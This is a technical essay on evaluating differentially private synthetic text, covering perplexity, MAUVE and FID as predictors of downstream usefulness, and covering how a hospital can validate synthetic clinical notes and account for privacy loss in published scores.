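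The training settings may also leave room for improvement. Liu and colleagues used modern accounting methods, searched for the best learning rate at each ε, and did about five times as much computing as in ordinary training. But their batches contained only 512 articles. Under the rule of thumb N√(ε/T), larger batches keep helping up to about 10,000 articles for a dataset of this size, with 3,000 updates and ε = 10. By a rough calculation, batches of that size would reduce the noise by a factor of about five but require 20 times as much computing.

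The same calculation shows that, with batches of 512, raising ε from 10 to 100 only about halves the noise. The low scores at ε = 100 therefore show that a much weaker guarantee is a poor substitute for larger batches and more data. They leave open whether DP-SGD could learn these facts under a reasonable budget.

Newer papers have not settled this question. The guided diffusion method of Pang and colleagues had better downstream scores than DP finetuning, but its noisy cluster centres probably cannot carry a new fact like Boreling's HP, because they record what kind of text is common and not what it says about each creature.

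Liu and colleagues plan to release new questions every quarter, but their project page lists only Geminon and the news from September 2025. Both collections are public, so models trained since then may have been trained on them. Anyone who tests a newer model should first ask it the questions without further training. If it already answers many of them correctly, the published code can generate a new set of creatures.

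## Can cheaper measures predict how useful a synthetic dataset will be?

To compare two generators by classifier accuracy, a team has to sample a full dataset from each, then train and tune classifiers on it. Kurakin and colleagues tried about 28 combinations of settings for every accuracy they reported, and repeated each search three times to get error bars. With BERT and 500,000 synthetic texts, one search took up to 80 hours. A hospital that wanted to compare ten learning rates for its generator would have to repeat this process ten times. If it releases the synthetic notes before anyone has decided how to use them, it may not have a classifier to train.

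Teams therefore look for measures that are easier to compute, most of which compare the synthetic text directly with real text. These are fairly good at telling better runs of the same method from worse ones, but much less reliable for choosing between methods. A high score also doesn't show that the text is useful.

### How the measures work

Perplexity measures how badly the generator predicts real text that it was not trained on. For a text of n tokens, it is

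PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the generator is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Finetuning software already calculates the loss from which perplexity is derived, so no text has to be sampled. Some papers instead use a separate language model to score the synthetic text, as *InvisibleInk* (2025), which presents a method of private text generation, does. That version rewards fluency, so a generator that wrote the same fluent sentence 10,000 times could score very well.

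A team can also compare simple statistics of the real and synthetic texts, such as their lengths and how often each word or pair of neighbouring words occurs.

MAUVE compares the texts by their general content and style:

1. An embedding model turns every real and synthetic text into a vector, with similar texts close together.
2. A clustering program sorts all the vectors into k groups.
3. The program calculates the share of the real texts in each cluster, which gives a histogram P, and the share of the synthetic texts, which gives a histogram Q.
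4. It compares the histograms through a curve called a divergence frontier.

The usual way to compare two histograms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/Qⱼ). It is infinite if any cluster contains real texts but no synthetic ones. MAUVE avoids this by comparing both histograms with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For each λ between 0 and 1, it plots the point

( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

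where c is a fixed constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and identical histograms score 1. The first coordinate falls when the generator writes kinds of text that are rare in the real collection, and the second falls when it leaves out kinds that are common there. Suppose the real notes split evenly between two clusters and the synthetic ones split 90 to 10. With λ = 0.5 and c = 5, the point is (0.56, 0.65), compared with (1, 1) for a perfect match.

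In practice, even two samples of real text score below 1. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend measuring this ceiling first, with the same sample size, and repeating the calculation on several random samples. Hu and colleagues note that using fewer clusters raises the score. They also found that embedding models in an earlier study processed only the first 75 to 256 tokens of each text, less than a tenth of an average MIMIC discharge summary.

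Sample size can change which generator ranks first. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) ranked generators by MAUVE using 128 samples and then 1,024. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher on one text collection, but at only 0.81 on OpenWebText, a varied collection of web pages. Ponomareva and colleagues describe MAUVE rankings as consistent across sample sizes, which seems too optimistic for varied text.

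FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) comes from image generation. As *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, explains, it uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings in each collection:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

A lower FID is better. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) points out that a single number like this can't distinguish between kinds of failure. A generator that mixes nonsense with good notes could get the same FID as one that writes only good notes but leaves out half the hospital's departments.

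### Predicting accuracy on reviews

Kurakin and colleagues compared all of these measures except FID with the accuracy of the downstream classifiers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure's ranking of the synthetic datasets and their ranking by classifier accuracy. MAUVE appears three times, each with a different embedding model.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
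| Perplexity | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| Single words | 0.74 ± 0.11 |
| Word pairs | 0.83 ± 0.09 |
| Text length | 0.88 ± 0.26 |
| MAUVE, BERT | 0.84 ± 0.62 |
| MAUVE, Sentence-T5 base | 0.88 ± 0.04 |
| MAUVE, Sentence-T5 3B | 0.93 ± 0.10 |

Some of the error bars are very wide. The result for MAUVE with BERT embeddings is compatible with almost no relationship, and the lead of MAUVE with the largest embedding model over perplexity is well within the error. Kurakin and colleagues recommend perplexity where it is available, which is sensible because it takes little compute and has the smallest error bar. They also stress that all these scores are useful only for ranking datasets against each other.

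The ranking task was probably rather easy, because the comparison included the datasets from the main experiment. Some of these were very poor, and very poor datasets raise a rank correlation just as failed settings do. The main experiment also had only 12 synthetic versions of IMDB to rank. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.91 over 12 datasets has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 0.98. The result is good evidence that perplexity can detect a badly chosen learning rate, but not that it can choose between LoRA ranks 8 and 16, whose classifiers differ by less than a point.

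Perplexity also measures the generator, not the dataset, so it doesn't change with the sampling settings. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 without truncation badly hurt the CNN's performance on IMDB but left the generator's perplexity unchanged.

Text length has a different weakness as a measure. The generator stops at 512 tokens, but 17% of the real IMDB reviews are longer, so even an excellent generator with that limit would not match the real lengths.

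Every measure that compares the real and synthetic text as a whole fails to detect wrong labels. Shuffling a synthetic dataset's labels would leave its word frequencies, text lengths, MAUVE and FID unchanged, but a classifier trained on it would do no better than guessing. Calculating the score separately for each class would reveal the problem.

### High similarity, few facts

Liu and colleagues calculated MAUVE for the synthetic articles in ContinuousBench, which tests whether a model can learn new facts from them. On Geminon, the collection about fictional creatures, MAUVE fell from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10 (the ceiling, from real text, was 0.87). Accuracy on questions about the new facts fell much further, from over 90% to about 3%.

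The next table shows all six generators. The perplexities are calculated from the generators' losses on held-out articles. The last column for each collection gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-weight model after training on the synthetic articles. Without that training, the model scores 1.1% on Geminon and 14.1% on News.

| Generator | ε | Geminon: perplexity | MAUVE | Questions | News: perplexity | MAUVE | Questions |
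|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | ∞ | 2.5 | 0.829 | 92.5% | 5.2 | 0.739 | 65.5% |
| 4B | 100 | 4.1 | 0.735 | 3.8% | 6.9 | 0.452 | 25.9% |
| 4B | 10 | 4.5 | 0.726 | 2.9% | 7.1 | 0.426 | 19.6% |
| 1B | ∞ | 2.6 | 0.817 | 92.7% | 6.5 | 0.659 | 60.9% |
| 1B | 100 | 4.5 | 0.748 | 9.0% | 8.8 | 0.424 | 23.6% |
| 1B | 10 | 5.2 | 0.685 | 2.8% | 9.0 | 0.341 | 17.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MAUVE doesn't track question accuracy closely, but it does very well here by the standard Kurakin and colleagues used. Its Spearman correlation with question accuracy over these six generators is 0.94 on both collections, because only one neighbouring pair is out of order in each. This figure is rough with only six generators, but it shows that the two studies don't contradict each other. More noise damages both the style of the articles and their facts, so a measure of style can put the generators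 in nearly the right order without showing that the facts have almost completely disappeared.

The clustering causes this. An article that gives Boreling's HP as 96 instead of 69 has almost the same embedding as a correct one, and will almost certainly be assigned to the same cluster. A synthetic collection could therefore have every number wrong and still have nearly the right histogram.

Perplexity is only weakly sensitive to factual accuracy because it averages over all tokens. Suppose one token in 100 states a fact, and the generator's probability for the correct token falls from 90% to 1%. The average loss rises by ln(90)/100, or about 0.045, which raises perplexity by less than 5%.

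A larger generator can easily offset a change of that size by predicting ordinary prose better. On News, the 1-billion-weight generator without privacy has a perplexity of 6.5 and a question accuracy of 60.9%. The 4-billion-weight generator at ε = 100 has a similar perplexity, 6.9, but a question accuracy of 25.9%. Perplexity is therefore safest for comparing runs of the same pretrained model.

Comparing scores across collections doesn't predict usefulness any better. At ε = 10, MAUVE is much lower on News than on Geminon, although the model learned more from the News articles.

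### Choosing between methods

The ranking is less reliable when a team compares different methods, because they can fail in different ways. For example, over ten rounds of selection with a 1-billion-weight model, Private Evolution's FID fell from 90.5 to 33.5 on Geminon and from 59.3 to 27.4 on News. The articles became much more like the real ones on average, but the model trained on them did slightly worse on the questions than the same model without that training. FID improved because the selection favoured the right style, but the unmodified model that generated the candidates had not learned the facts.

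Similarity is not a safe guide to usefulness, even for classification. Liu and colleagues suggest that MAUVE may correlate better with usefulness for tasks such as sentiment or topic classification, where a domain's typical style and vocabulary are often enough, and the results on reviews fit this. But when Sun and colleagues compared private finetuning with AUG-PE, the text version of Private Evolution, MAUVE was a poor predictor of which method was better for classification. These are their results at ε = 4, with F1 averaged over three classifiers.

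| Dataset | MAUVE, finetuning | MAUVE, AUG-PE | F1, finetuning | F1, AUG-PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoC | 0.18 | 0.01 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| N2C2'08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| PsyTAR | 0.42 | 0.02 | 41.6 | 62.1 |
| DMSAFN | 0.18 | 0.01 | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| ASYLAX | 0.01 | 0.01 | 34.8 | 49.3 |

MAUVE favours the better method on HoC and, by a tiny margin, on N2C2'08, but the worse one on PsyTAR and DMSAFN. It doesn't distinguish between the two on ASYLAX. On PsyTAR, text lengths and the names in the texts also favoured finetuning by a wide margin, but classifiers trained on its synthetic text did no better than always guessing the most common class.

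Two of the published samples suggest why. For the label "Adverse Drug Effects", the finetuned generator wrote "I have had a few side effects", which is as short as a real post but doesn't mention a specific symptom. AUG-PE produced a long, formal list that included blurry vision, a dry mouth and dizziness. The list doesn't read like a social media post, but a classifier can learn from it which words go with the label.

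Similarity therefore predicts usefulness when the task depends on the features that the similarity measure captures. Matching style and topic helps a lot with film reviews, but it is not enough for tasks that need specific content, such as a creature's HP or the symptoms that mark a side effect.

Quick measures of content exist, but they are crude. *InvisibleInk* counts the medical terms in synthetic notes to check how much detail they contain. Such a count would detect a generator that writes only vague notes, but it would miss factual errors, because a note that names the wrong drug as the cause of a rash contains as many medical terms as a correct one.

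### Scores that read private text

Every measure that uses the hospital's real notes is a query on private data. If the hospital publishes the score, or uses it to decide which generator to release, the ε from finetuning alone no longer bounds the total privacy loss.

Repeated similarity scores can leak a lot about the training data. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023), Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data by querying one trained generator and vendors' similarity checks. Training the generator with DP did not stop the attack. A single MAUVE score would reveal far less, but the DP guarantee doesn't cover it either.

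The hospital can protect perplexity with Laplace noise, as it can validation accuracy, if it caps each note's average loss. With 2,500 held-out notes and a cap of 5, publishing one score at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003. On Geminon, the losses of the 4-billion-weight generators at ε = 10 and ε = 100 differ by 0.1, so this noise would hardly affect the comparison.

MAUVE needs more care because its clustering step normally uses the real notes too. The hospital can avoid this by forming the clusters from public or DP synthetic text, then adding noise to the number of real notes in each cluster. At ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is a lot if 2,500 notes are spread over 500 clusters, an average of five per cluster, but very little with 50 clusters. As long as the clusters stay fixed, the hospital can compare any number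 of synthetic datasets with the same noisy histogram without losing any more privacy.

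## How should a synthetic dataset be validated before it is used?

The hospital can use similarity scores to judge which of two finetuning runs went better, but not whether the synthetic notes are good enough to use. Judging that requires a test on real notes, for the university's intended task. The hospital has to plan this test before it finetunes the generator, because notes used in finetuning no longer provide a fair test.

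### Splitting the records

The hospital should divide patients, not notes, into training, validation and test groups. If one patient had notes in both the training and test groups, the generator could learn her unusual combination of illnesses from one note, and recognising it in another would inflate the classifier's test score. Splitting by patient also means that the privacy losses from finetuning and from published test scores affect different people.

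A simple way to do this is to run each patient number through a keyed hash, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and use the result to assign the patient to a group. The patient will then be in the same group when the hospital makes a new dataset next year. But patient numbers are imperfect identifiers. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that some people have several accounts and others share one, so the hospital should merge duplicate files first.

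Doctors copy passages from one note to the next and use templates for routine visits, so a test note can be a near-duplicate of a training note. When that happens, the hospital should delete the test note. If it deleted the training note instead, one test patient's record could change which notes from several other patients go into finetuning, and the accounting for DP-SGD doesn't cover that. But routine notes are also part of a hospital's real work, so it is worth calculating the score internally both with and without the near-duplicates. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the classifier relies on passages it has in effect seen before.

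The hospital then withholds the test notes until it has finalized the generator, the filters and the classifier's settings. It should write down in advance which score counts, which groups of patients it will check, and how low a score would stop the release. Suppose the university had 100 classifiers that were all truly 90% accurate, and picked the one that scored best on 7,600 test notes. If their errors were unrelated, the winner's score would overstate its accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points. The university should therefore choose one or two finalists using the synthetic validation set, which is usually good enough for comparing settings, and submit only those for testing.

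### Six scores to report together

The hospital can't tell much about what produced a classifier's accuracy on real notes from that score alone, so it needs scores for six versions of the same classifier. One is untrained, and the other five are trained separately on text from the generator before finetuning, DP synthetic text, non-private synthetic text, real text with DP, and real text without DP.

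| Compare the score for | with the score for | to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | No training | The most there is to gain |
| Text from the unfinetuned generator | No training | The gain that needs no private data |
| DP synthetic text | Text from the unfinetuned generator | What private finetuning added |
| Non-private synthetic text | DP synthetic text | The loss from clipping and noise |
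| Real text | Non-private synthetic text | The loss from replacing real text with generated text |
| Real text with DP | DP synthetic text | The accuracy given up, if any, by releasing text instead of one private model |

In an invented example, a classifier scores 85% with no training, 88% with text from the unfinetuned generator, 89% with DP synthetic text, 92% with non-private synthetic text, 90% with DP training on real text and 94% with real text. The DP synthetic notes gain 4 of the 9 points that the real notes gain, but text from the unfinetuned generator gains 3 without using any private notes. I would not release the synthetic notes on these figures just for this classifier. The one extra point may not be worth the risk to the patients, and DP training on the real notes gives a better classifier.

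Few papers report enough scores to be read this way. Kurakin and colleagues report four of the six scores and omit the two that involve no private data. Liu and colleagues require a reference run with no training, but not one that uses text from the unfinetuned generator. *SynBench* reports scores for random and majority guessing, which are the natural substitute for a no-training score when the classifier is a model like BERT that can't perform the task without training.

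The comparisons are fair only if every run uses the same classifier, the same range of settings and, for the synthetic runs, the same number of texts. Liu and colleagues go further and fix the whole training recipe, so that nobody can raise a score by tuning the classifier instead of improving the text. A fixed recipe suits a public benchmark, but a hospital with one task in mind learns more by tuning the classifier on the synthetic validation set, as the university will.

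### How uncertain is the score?

Even a classifier whose true accuracy is 90% will score a little above or below that on any particular test set. With n independent test records and true accuracy p, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For an accuracy of p = 0.9, the sampling error is 0.19 percentage points on the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB and 0.34 points on the 7,600 test items of AGNews. Kurakin and colleagues report BERT's accuracy on AGNews at ε = 1 as 89.4 ± 0.1. The ± 0.1 is less than a third of the sampling error because it measures the spread between repeated rounds of classifier training instead.

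When two classifiers are scored on the same test set, only the records that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If these records make up a share d of the n test records, the standard error of the difference is at most √(d/n). For AGNews with d = 8%, that is 0.32 points, so the 0.4-point gap between DP synthetic text and DP training on that dataset is only about 1.2 standard errors.

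Error bars of this kind also leave out variation from the generator, a limit that *SynBench* states for its own intervals. A second finetuning run would draw different batches and noise, and sampling would then produce different texts.

A side experiment by Kurakin and colleagues hints at how much this can matter. They applied LoRA only to the dense layers outside attention and varied the rank, using IMDB at ε = 1.

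| LoRA rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.2% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| CNN | 86.8% | 81.6% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 85.1% |

Ranks 8 and 48 do worse than neighbouring ranks for no obvious reason, and BERT's error bars are at most 0.7 points. Each rank is a separate finetuning run, so the most likely explanation is chance differences between runs. If rank makes no real difference in this range, the standard deviation between runs is about 1.0 points for BERT and 1.8 for the CNN. But with LoRA in all layers, BERT's scores at the same ranks stay within half a point of each other. The variation evidently depends on the method, so a team can't assume a value for it.

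The hospital needs to train several generators only if its question is about a method, such as whether LoRA is better than full finetuning or whether next year's dataset will be as good. To assess how useful these 100,000 synthetic notes are, it is enough to train the classifier on them repeatedly and account for the sampling error of the test set.

For a method, let g be the standard deviation between generators and c the standard deviation between classifiers trained on the same synthetic text. With G generators and C classifiers for each, the standard error of the average is

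SE = √( g²/G + c²/(G·C) + p(1 − p)/n )

Suppose the standard deviation of accuracy is g = 1.0 point across generators and c = 0.3 points across classifiers. On IMDB's test set, one generator with three classifiers then gives a standard error of 1.03 points, while three generators with one classifier each give 0.63. The usual design therefore repeats the wrong step by retraining the classifier instead of the generator. Three generators are still very few for estimating g, so a 95% interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. With five runs it extends only 1.2, so five is a sensible target when a decision depends on the comparison.

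The work takes less computing than it seems to, because much of the time goes into searching for good classifier settings, and the team can do that once and reuse the settings. The quickest LoRA finetuning run by Kurakin and colleagues took 3 hours, so five runs of that length would take 15 hours.

The privacy loss is harder to avoid. In the IMDB example, publishing results from five generators at ε = 1 each gives a total ε of about 2.5. The hospital can instead measure the variation on a similar public dataset. If it uses the real notes, it should decide beforehand which of the five synthetic datasets to release. Picking the one with the best score on real data would leak information and make the dataset look better than it is.

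### Who can run the final test?

The university can't test its classifier on real notes because it holds only synthetic ones. It has to send the finished classifier to the hospital for testing or find real notes elsewhere. Testing on notes from a second hospital is also valuable, because a classifier that works on one hospital's notes may not work on another's.

The hospital should accept the classifier as a file of weights in a standard format and run it with its own code, because a program written by the university could copy test notes into its output. It should run the classifier on an isolated machine and send back only the agreed scores. When the real data stays on people's phones, Ponomareva and colleagues describe federated evaluation, in which the developer sends the model to the phones and each phone tests it on its own data.

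An accuracy score alone can reveal something about a patient. Suppose someone at the university has the text of one patient's note and wants to know whether the hospital labelled it as a drug reaction. They submit two classifiers that differ only in how they label that note. If the note is in the test set, the exact accuracies differ by 1/25,000 and the higher one reveals the hospital's label; otherwise they are equal. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the attacker can adjust the classifiers' other answers until a difference of 1/25,000 changes the rounded score.

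Noise does protect the patient. If each of the 25,000 test patients contributes one note, one patient can change the accuracy by at most 1/25,000. For ε = 0.1, the hospital adds Laplace noise with scale

1/(n·ε) = 1/(25,000 × 0.1) = 0.0004

or 0.04 percentage points. If a patient can contribute up to m test notes, the scale has to be m times larger. The same applies if one training patient's notes can remove several test notes as near-duplicates, so the hospital should cap that number as well.

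The noise shrinks faster than the sampling error as the test set grows:

| Test patients | Sampling error at 90% accuracy | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.19 points | 0.06 points |
| 7,600 | 0.34 points | 0.19 points |
| 500 | 1.34 points | 2.83 points |

With 25,000 patients, privacy for one published score barely reduces its accuracy. With 500, ε = 0.1 makes the score nearly useless, and the hospital would need an ε closer to 1.

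This noise protects only the test patients. The generator's DP guarantee also protects the training patients when a classifier is trained on its synthetic notes, because post-processing preserves the guarantee. Classifiers trained without DP on real notes, or on non-private synthetic notes, have no such protection. Removing one training patient could change their predictions on many test notes, and noise scaled to a single test note wouldn't hide that change. The hospital should keep these two reference scores internal, or publish them and state plainly that the guarantee doesn't cover them. It can publish the score for a classifier trained with DP on real notes, but the ε of that training adds to the generator's.

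### Answering many requests

If the university returns every month with a better classifier, the losses for the test patients add up. For long series there is a tighter rule, called advanced composition. Ponomareva and colleagues give it for k releases at ε each:

ε_total = ε · √( 2k · ln(1/δ′) ) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

Here δ′ is a small extra probability of failure. With δ′ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.1 per score, the total ε for a hundred scores is about 5.9, compared with 10 by simple addition. For fewer than about 29 scores, simple addition gives the lower total.

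It is better to fix the total first. Suppose the hospital allows ε = 0.5 for a hundred scores on 25,000 patients. With Laplace noise and simple addition, each score gets noise with a standard deviation of 1.13 points. Gaussian noise suits long lists better, because its size grows with √k rather than k:

√( 2 ln(1.25/δ) ) · √k / (n·ε)

For δ = 0.00001, this is 0.39 points. Once the hospital has used up the total, it should retire the test set and collect notes from new patients. This would be a good idea even if privacy weren't a concern, because people who see a hundred scores on the same notes will start to fit their classifiers to those notes.

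### More than one number

A classifier that never finds a reaction is still 98% accurate if only 2% of notes describe one. The hospital should therefore report at least recall, the share of true reactions that the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. It should report both for every group of patients it named in advance, because in the study by Ramesh and colleagues the gap between racial groups widened without showing in the overall score.

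Publishing each of these figures separately would use up the privacy budget quickly, but the hospital can publish one table of counts instead. The table sorts the test patients by true label, by the classifier's predicted probability of a reaction (in ten bands) and by patient group. With five groups, it has 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 cells. Each patient with one test note falls into exactly one cell, so adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to every count gives the whole table a privacy guarantee of ε. The hospital can then calculate recall, precision and accuracy from the noisy counts with no further privacy loss.

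At ε = 0.1, the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 14 patients, which would obscure the result for a group with 20 reactions. At ε = 1, the standard deviation falls to 1.4. Even without noise, recall estimates for very small groups are imprecise. If the classifier finds 16 of 20 reactions, the standard error of its recall is 9 percentage points.

Ponomareva and colleagues suggest summarising group differences by adding up the absolute gaps between each group's error rate and the overall rate. For false positives, this is Σ |r − r_g|, where r is the overall rate and r_g is the rate in group g. None of the gaps can be negative, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. With five groups of 100 reaction-free patients each and a true false positive rate of 10% in every group, the expected sum is still about 11 percentage points. A hospital that publishes this sum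 also needs to publish the value expected by chance.

The probability bands also show whether the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the notes it gives a probability of 80% describe a reaction. Synthetic training data can easily spoil calibration. If half of the synthetic notes describe a reaction but only 2% of the real ones do, the classifier's odds are 49 times too high. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and dividing by 49 gives odds of 0.082 to 1, or a probability of 7.5%, so most of the notes scored at 80% would be false alarms. The correction takes one line of code, but it assumes that reactions and other notes each look the same in the synthetic and the real data, so someone has to check the result on real notes.

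Finally, someone who knows the subject should read the synthetic notes. Ponomareva and colleagues call developer "eyeballing" and extensive data analysis invaluable. A doctor who reads 300 random notes and finds no invented drug or impossible dose can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the notes contain such an error.

### What to state about privacy

The value of ε means little without its conditions. The appendix in which Kurakin and colleagues disclose theirs, following an earlier guide to private machine learning, is a good model. A hospital releasing synthetic notes should state:

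- the values of ε and δ, and whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, removing or replacing a record
- what counts as one record, how many notes each patient could contribute, and whether the software split long notes or joined short ones
- whom patients have to trust, which here means the hospital itself
- every use of the private notes, including tuning runs, label counts, filters, similarity scores and test scores, and whether ε covers it
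- the accounting method, the way the software really drew its batches, and the software version
- the pretrained model, and what the hospital knows about overlap between its pretraining text and the private notes
- earlier releases that used the same patients
- the results of any audit, with the attack and its detection rate at 1% false positives

Packing, which joins short texts into one training example, is common in language model training and easy to overlook in private finetuning. Clipping then applies to the joined text, and a single text can be split between two examples. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning packing off when using standard private finetuning software.

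The audit has to match what the hospital releases. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work showing that generators with the same ε and δ can leak quite different amounts in practice if their batch sizes, learning rates or numbers of updates differ. An audit of a generator trained with last year's settings is therefore weak evidence about one trained with different settings this year. If planted canaries would spoil the notes, the hospital can train a second generator in the same way with canaries added, and audit that one. An audit of the generator covers any number of samples, but an audit of the synthetic text covers only that text, so the hospital has to repeat it whenever it samples more.

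### How this compares with "How to DP-fy Your Data"

Much of the procedure agrees with the survey by Ponomareva and colleagues. They insist on testing the data for its specific use, because data that does well on one measure can fail on another, and on using a test model as close as possible to the one that will be deployed. For production systems, they consider a live comparison with real users the most definitive evidence. They also want sensitive data kept in isolated environments, where only reviewed code can reach it and intermediate files are deleted automatically after use.

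The survey is weaker on attribution. To assess usefulness, it generally advises comparing models trained on original and on synthetic data, but this can't show whether the unfinetuned generator would have done as well, which is why the six scores matter. To assess uncertainty, it advises repeating the MAUVE calculation, which captures the randomness of the sample but not that of private finetuning.

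Ponomareva and colleagues say any analysis of sensitive data should itself be DP. For federated data, they suggest comparing the synthetic text with DP statistics from users' devices. But for centrally held text, their advice on quality measures doesn't include a privacy budget for comparing synthetic with real text, although publishing a score from that comparison requires one.

Strict deletion conflicts with keeping a locked test set, which is useful only if it lasts. A reasonable compromise is to delete the generator, the non-private synthetic notes and the other intermediate files on schedule, but keep the test notes until a fixed date and log every access to them.

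The survey gives much fuller advice than most work on synthetic text about lineage, the record of where a dataset came from and what people later did with it. If the hospital released a new dataset every month at ε = 1 per patient, a patient with notes in all twelve months would have a guarantee of only ε = 12 for the year. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend storing the identifiers of everyone whose data went into each release, along with the maximum number of records per person, and checking these records before the next release. They acknowledge that the list of identifiers is highly sensitive. Some hospitals could more simply use the keyed hash to assign each patient to a single month's release, but each release would then have much less data.

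Lineage also matters when measuring accuracy. If a company mixes the synthetic notes into the training data of a new medical model, and the hospital later tests that model on its original training notes, the score may be too high. A search for duplicates would probably find nothing, since the synthetic notes are not copies. Ponomareva and colleagues hope that good DP data would give nearly the same score on the source records as on unseen ones, but say that this still needs testing. The hospital can measure the difference by scoring the same classifier on the source records and on the locked test set, but only the test-set score is evidence of how the classifier will do on new patients.
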